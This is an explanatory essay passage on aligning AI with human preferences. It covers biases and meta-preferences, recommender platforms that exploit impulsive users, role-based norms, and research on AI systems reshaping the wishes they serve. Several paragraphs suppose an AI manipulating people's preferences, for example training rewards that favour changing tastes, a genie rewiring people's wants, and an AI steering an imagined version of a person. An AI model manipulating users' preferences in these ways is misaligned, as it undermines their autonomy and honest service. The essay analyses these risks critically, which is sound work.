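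Jack's own opinion is probably a better guide. *Learning (meta-)preferences* suggests counting something as a bias only if the person would call it one. By that rule Jack's craving is a bias, but a taste for television isn't one if the viewer is content with it. The rule is harder to apply when people's principles conflict with choices they are happy with. Suppose you believe that your choice shouldn't depend on options you don't take, but at dinner you politely take the second-largest slice of cake, which you would have left if the larger one weren't there. You would probably keep your manners and make an exception to the principle. To know this, an AI has to learn what you think of your principles as well as your choices, and you may be just as divided about your principles.

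### When the user has to do the teaching

Recommendation systems already learn from people who give in to temptation. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) studies what such people can do about it. In the model, a careful part of the mind decides whether to start listening, and an impulsive part decides when to stop. The platform tries to keep people listening for as long as possible.

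One of Shirali's examples is a woman who wants calm music while she works but also likes a singer whose songs distract her. Suppose the singer keeps her listening for 30 minutes and calm music for 10. If she accepts both whenever the platform offers them, it will choose the singer. For calm music to bring the platform more listening time on average, she must accept the singer less than a third of the time, because a third of 30 minutes is 10. Each time she refuses, she misses music she would have enjoyed, and the platform will take longer to learn her preference if many other users do want the singer.

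Shirali proves that each type of user has a critical horizon. Users who look further ahead than this can train the platform to serve them, and the rest end up serving the platform's goal. The critical horizon can be long, so the people who most need protection from their impulses may be the least able to get it. Adding a button can make the horizon much shorter, even if pressing the button does nothing except take a little effort. By pressing it, a user shows the platform that her careful self doesn't want the singer now, without having to give up the music.

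The model assumes that the platform responds perfectly to its users and, in the case Shirali analyses most closely, has only two kinds of content. It also assumes that the woman's careful self knows what is good for her, so she is weak-willed rather than a novice. The button wouldn't help someone who had never heard calm music. But the button is an easy way to get evidence that the platform would otherwise have to guess from hours of misleading behaviour.

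### Norms for the job

The most radical response to these difficulties is to stop treating preferences as the target. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that RLHF and most similar methods assume that a single scale can represent what a person wants. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and may have no settled way of weighing these against each other. A person's preferences also change over time and between situations, so it is unclear which ones an AI should match. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think an AI should instead follow the norms of its role, and that the people it affects should negotiate and agree on those norms.

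The case for having an AI follow norms is strong when the woman in the city asks it about the farm. A good adviser would tell her about the winter buses, correct her if she was wrong about the rent, and not play on her fear of loneliness. The AI can do this without knowing how she ranks company against quiet, which matters because she hasn't decided. Norms can also differ by job. A tutor should sometimes refuse to give a student the answer, while an assistant that fills in forms should usually do what it's asked. And people can read a norm, argue about it and check whether the AI follows it, which they can't easily do with a prediction of what they would want if they knew more.

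Someone who favours extrapolation could reply that a good assistant has to guess what people would want anyway. A friend who brings you lemonade when there is no orange juice is following a norm of helpfulness, but the norm doesn't specify lemonade, so the friend has to guess that you would want it. This is true, but it supports only guesses that you would readily accept, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could include those in an assistant's role.

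A more worrying reply is that people negotiate norms using the knowledge and values they have at the time. Americans in 1800 could have agreed on detailed norms for household servants without asking anyone they had enslaved. Requiring the agreement of everybody affected would have helped, but people then disagreed about who counted, just as we may be wrong about whether chimpanzees count. Extrapolation lets us ask which norms people would accept if they understood more.

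How strong this point is depends on whether people can change the norms later. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine many AI systems with different jobs, rather than one powerful system that serves all of humanity. A bad norm for AI tutors could do harm for years, but parents and teachers could see the results and replace it. Yudkowsky was worried about a machine whose first instructions people might never be able to change. If we ever build one, a set of norms that seems fair to people today won't be enough. For systems that people can still correct, norms have the advantage that people can write them without simulating humanity.

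### A system that helps to make the wishes it finds

Extrapolation starts from what a person wants now, but an AI that she uses every day may have helped produce those wants. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that people form preferences by interacting with tools and other people. Even the way a question is asked can affect the answer. For example, people like a medical treatment better when they hear how many patients survive it than when they hear how many die, although the numbers mean the same thing. Kanwal and Tran also cite an experiment with 689,003 Facebook users in which changing the posts people saw affected the emotions they expressed, though expressing an emotion isn't the same as having a new preference.

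They describe each step of an interaction like this:

(xₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁) ~ P(· | xₜ, θₜ, bₜ, aₜ, mₜ)

Here x is the state of the world, θ is what the person wants, b is what she believes, a is the AI's action, and m is how the system presents things to her. In the formula, what she wants next depends partly on the AI. Most training methods treat θ as something the AI can't change, so they can reward an AI for changing people's tastes, as could a rating given after five years on the farm. The genie that rewired everybody to want nothing except to lie on the ground is an extreme case.

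Kanwal and Tran don't try to prevent all influence, which they think is impossible. They would let an AI pursue a person's well-being only within five limits:

- It shouldn't set her momentary urges, goals and deeper values against one another.
- She should still endorse what happened when she looks back on it.
- It shouldn't change her preferences too much or too fast, compared with how they would have developed otherwise.
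- It shouldn't make her factual mistakes worse.
- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The limits work better together than separately. The pill that makes people approve of murder would pass the second limit but fail the third. The third also needs care, since a good teacher may change a student more than an advertisement does. For education, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing the AI with a human tutor. They admit that comparing it with no influence would be wrong for someone whose preferences are already leading her into addiction. They also leave open how to measure a change in preferences and how much change to allow, so this is a research plan that developers can't use yet.

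The extrapolator can point out that two of the five limits, asking whether a person would endorse the result and making sure that factual errors aren't behind her wishes, are ways of asking what a better-informed version of her would want. Kanwal and Tran add restrictions on how the AI gets her there, but they still need some idea of which changes are improvements.

The extrapolator can also try to start from wishes the AI hasn't influenced. *Learning (meta-)preferences* suggests using a person's behaviour over the past year, if the AI had no influence on it. Trott would have a superintelligence ask what a person would have wanted if she had considered the matter carefully before the AI existed. This removes the AI's motive to change what she wants now, because doing so wouldn't alter the target. But the AI still has to choose what the imagined version of her reads first, and could use that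 choice to steer that version. An early starting date also leaves out whatever she has learned since, which is how the programmers of 1800 would have gone wrong.

For an ordinary assistant, developers could measure some of this influence. Suppose the woman in the city has discussed her weekends with an AI for a year and now says she wants to live on a farm. The AI may have helped her notice something about herself, or it may have mentioned farms so often that she grew attached to the idea. She might not be able to tell which happened. Developers could give a random group of users a version that mentions farms less often. If far fewer people in that group than among other users end up wanting to live on a farm, the assistant is probably causing much of the desire. The developers would then have to find out whether it did so by telling people things about farms that they were glad to know.
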